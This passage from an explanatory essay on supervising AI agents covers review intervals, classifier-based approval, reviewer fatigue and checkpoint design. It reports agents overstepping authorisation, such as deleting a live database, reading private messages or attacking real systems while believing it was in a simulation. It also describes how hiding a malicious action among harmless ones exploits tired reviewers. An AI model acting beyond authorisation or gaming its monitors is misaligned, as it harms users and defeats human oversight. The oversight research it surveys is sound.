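| Missing information | Notice gaps and look up recorded facts | Saying what they meant |
| Authority | Enforce permissions that someone has already granted | Granting new ones |
| Judgement of quality | Run tests and compare claims with sources | Judging work that has no test |
| Chance to stop | Stop at a limit or after repeated blocks | Changing their mind, or spotting a problem that no limit covers |

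Agents mostly stop to get information or decisions rather than permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when Claude Code stopped of its own accord, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a request in 13%, to get credentials or access in 12%, and to ask for approval in 11%. Better tools could replace some of the requests for test results, but the agent would still need to ask which approach the user prefers.

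It is hard to automate the check on whether a user has authorised an action, because that depends on interpreting what the user's words cover. Claude Code's automatic mode, in which a second model reviews risky actions, let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For example, a request to clean up a pull request doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

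Software can easily stop a run, but it sometimes does so by mistake. Automatic mode calls the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if no user is present. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's tests. At that rate, an agent would reach 20 false blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions, so a very long unattended run could end without the agent doing anything wrong.

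### How often to review

Decades ago, computer engineers calculated how often a long-running program should save its state. The same calculation gives a rough interval for human review.

Suppose each review takes time $C$, errors arrive on average every $M$ of working time, and the person reviews the work after every $t$. Reviews then add $C/t$ to the running time. An error is equally likely to fall anywhere between two reviews, so the agent has to redo half an interval of work on average. This happens once every $M$, which adds $t/(2M)$. The total overhead is

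$$W(t) = \frac{C}{t} + \frac{t}{2M}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best interval and the overhead at that interval:

$$t = \sqrt{2CM}, \qquad W_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{M}}$$

This is the Young–Daly formula. In 1974, Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* applied it to an IBM computer that took 15 seconds to save its state and had an error about every 15 hours. The best interval between saves was 21 minutes.

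If a review takes five minutes and an agent makes an error every four hours, a person should review the agent's work about every 49 minutes, at an overhead of 20%. If the agent makes one error a day, the interval rises to two hours and the overhead falls to 8%. An agent that makes a sixth as many errors therefore still needs about 40% as many reviews.

Applying the formula to human review is only an analogy. It assumes that every review finds every error, that the agent can undo the damage by redoing the work, and that it can keep everything it did before the error. If the reviewer can't tell where the error began, the agent has to restart from the last review and loses all the work done since then. *A survey on checkpointing strategies* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues) derives $t = \sqrt{CM}$ for this case, when $C$ covers both checking and saving.

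The table shows how much these assumptions matter. In the last row, each review has an independent 50% chance of finding an error, so an error goes undetected for an average of one and a half intervals.

| Five-minute reviews | Error every 4 hours | Error every 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Finds every error and where it began | Every 49 min, 20% overhead | Every 2 h, 8% overhead |
| Finds every error but not where it began | Every 35 min, 29% overhead | Every 85 min, 12% overhead |
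| Finds half of the errors and where they began | Every 28 min, 35% overhead | Every 69 min, 14% overhead |

Time spent waiting for the reviewer also counts toward $C$. If the agent sits idle for 25 minutes before each five-minute review, $C$ is 30 minutes. With an error every four hours, the best interval is two hours and the overhead is 50%. The overhead is lower if the agent can continue with other work while it waits.

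Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a more detailed model for agents. It includes the time a person needs to confirm a result and find the first wrong step, and the time the agent needs to redo the work from there. It works backwards from the end of the task to find the review points that minimise the total time. In one simulated 16-step task, the model placed a review after nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, but only one at the end when the agent got 99% right. At 99%, the simple formula gives a similar answer of about one review every 14 steps.

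They then asked 48 people to supervise simulated agents that were shopping, editing images and playing a cooking game. Reviewing during the task, rather than only once at the end, cut the average completion time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred it. It saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

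Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so the study probably overstates the benefit for a reliable agent. But in the logs described earlier, agents in failed runs often went wrong early, which supports putting the first review near the start.

### How people review agents

By the formula, a person who misses more errors should review more often. In practice, more frequent reviews can make people less attentive.

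Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. To test for carelessness, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.

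The testers rejected 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while automatic mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They caught six of the 116 commands that automatic mode missed, so having them review everything it allowed would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the product. The testers had no stake in the code, and developers may be more careful with their own projects. Still, the gap is very large, and the decline during sessions is consistent with people getting tired of approving prompts. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automatic mode is better than constant approvals, but notes that it would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

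People who must approve every action an agent takes can still let through many that overstep. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks with 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of those seven.

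In another group, a model reviewed each action and referred the doubtful ones to the person. It referred all seven, but people approved 46% of them. Approving one isn't always a mistake, because a user may welcome an offer to call the airport and can authorise the call on the spot. The automatic check detected that authority was missing and left the person to decide whether to grant it.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", but 81% of their rules were "ask", apparently because they were reluctant to commit to a general rule. When prompted, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. This group blocked the fewest unrequested actions overall, yet its members felt no less in control than the others.

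Reviewers also miss errors that nothing draws attention to. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed its checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't expose the problem. Like agents reviewing their own work, human reviewers therefore depend heavily on an outside signal, such as a failed check, to find errors.

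Human review can also fail because of what the reviewer is shown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Full logs don't solve this, because people overlook small but important errors in them, as *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found with a computer-use agent. In that study, a redesigned display reduced the time people took to find errors.

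A useful prompt for the customer database described earlier would show the effect of the command and compare it with the request:

```
Delete 12,000 customer accounts?
You asked for: 40 test accounts
Also affected: 11,960 accounts not created in the trial
Can be undone: no
```

Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. Anthropic's study of autonomy found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic infers from this that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when necessary. They may also be giving it harder tasks, which would need more correction.

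In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the limit was 25 reviews, sending the reviewer all 125 actions let through 57% of the dangerous ones. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced the share of dangerous ones let through to 42%.

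This result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it doesn't show what the best level is for real people. Anthropic's testers did get worse with repeated prompts, but they caught only 17% even early in a session, while Turan assumes a perfect start. The simulation also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue. When the harness sent most routine actions to the reviewer, an attack that hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of success.

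### Where to place checkpoints

Designers can place checkpoints at fixed intervals, before irreversible actions, or whenever the agent is unsure. Each rule would catch a different mistake described earlier.

| Rule | Mistake it could catch | Mistake it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every so many minutes or steps | The agent that renamed its own account and then waited for a reply from the wrong person | The PocketOS deletion, which took seconds |
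| Before irreversible actions | The PocketOS deletion | GPT-5 building a website in the wrong folder |
| When the agent is unsure | The choice between two employees called Sarah | The agent that renamed its account, because it believed it had asked the right person |

Scheduling human checkpoints at fixed intervals requires no understanding of the task, and these checkpoints are useful for catching mistakes that can be undone but waste hours of work. However, they interrupt good runs as often as bad ones, and a harmful action can take effect long before the next review.

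Requiring human approval only before irreversible actions lets most of a run proceed without interruption. Anthropic classified about a million tool calls from its customers' agents and judged that only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, a run of 2,000 actions would need 16 approvals. An agent that answers customers' emails would need far more, because it can't take back any of its messages. This rule also depends on the harness recognising which actions are irreversible, which is difficult when the agent works through a general command line.

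Having the agent ask for help when it is uncertain requires the least human attention, if the agent judges its uncertainty well. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests some awareness of its limits. Anthropic cautions that it may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The main problem is that this approach misses mistakes the agent makes confidently. Claude Mythos 5, for example, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems.

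*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines several triggers in one rule:

$$\text{ask a person} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau \;\lor\; a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B$$

The agent pauses if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold $\tau$, if the action $a$ is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds the budget $B$ that it may spend without approval. The rule has no time limit, so an agent with a confident but false belief could work for days without triggering it. A periodic review would close that gap.

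Having a person review the plan before work begins is probably the best single checkpoint to add. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must happen because users changed their minds, not because the plan was wrong, but they show that people engage with plans. Reviewing a plan also lets the person correct a misunderstanding before the agent builds on it, and one decision covers many steps.

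Commercial products already combine these rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

### Thousands of agents and irreversible acts

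TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands. Having people approve every action is not feasible at that scale. If a company runs 1,000 agents and each takes 2,000 actions a day, approving all two million actions at five seconds each would take about 350 people working eight-hour days, and most of them would click "approve" without reading.

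Periodic reviews need fewer people. With a five-minute review after every two hours of work, one person can cover at most 25 agents, so 1,000 agents would need 40 reviewers on duty.

Limiting approval to irreversible actions also helps, but less than it first appears. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, the company would still have 16,000 approvals a day. At a minute each, 33 people could handle them, but each person would see about 480 prompts a day. Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of dangerous commands after about 50 prompts. Limiting each reviewer to 50 a day would take 320 people.

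For this reason, Anthropic argues against laws that would require a person to approve every action. It expects such rules to create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and would rather focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells autonomous agents, so it also has a commercial interest in this position, but its data and Yan's support the narrower point that a person's approval doesn't guarantee a careful review.

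The case for keeping approval on irreversible acts rests partly on cost. Suppose a share $p$ of a certain kind of action is harmful, each harmful action costs $c$, and a reviewer catches a share $q$ of them. An approval that costs $k$ in the reviewer's time is worthwhile if

$$q \times p \times c > k$$

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones, and each approval takes $1 of the reviewer's time. Approval then pays for itself when a mistake costs more than $2,000. Wrongly deleting a live database easily costs more than that, while a mistake in a routine email usually doesn't. If fatigue cuts the catch rate to 5%, the threshold rises to $20,000, so tiring reviewers with low-stakes approvals makes their review of high-stakes actions less valuable.

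A waiting period for deletions, like the one Railway introduced, lowers $c$ and can make some approvals unnecessary. For other actions, a person can review the results in batches before they take effect. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists this as a common alternative to approval in advance. For example, an agent could draft 200 emails, and a person could read a sample before the harness sends them.

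The other reason to keep human approval is that it gives the agent permission to act. A classifier can only estimate whether the owner of a database would agree to delete it. Anthropic made automatic mode the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Similarly, an engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four coding sessions at once without approving each step, but switches back to manual review when Claude Code's work affects other teams.
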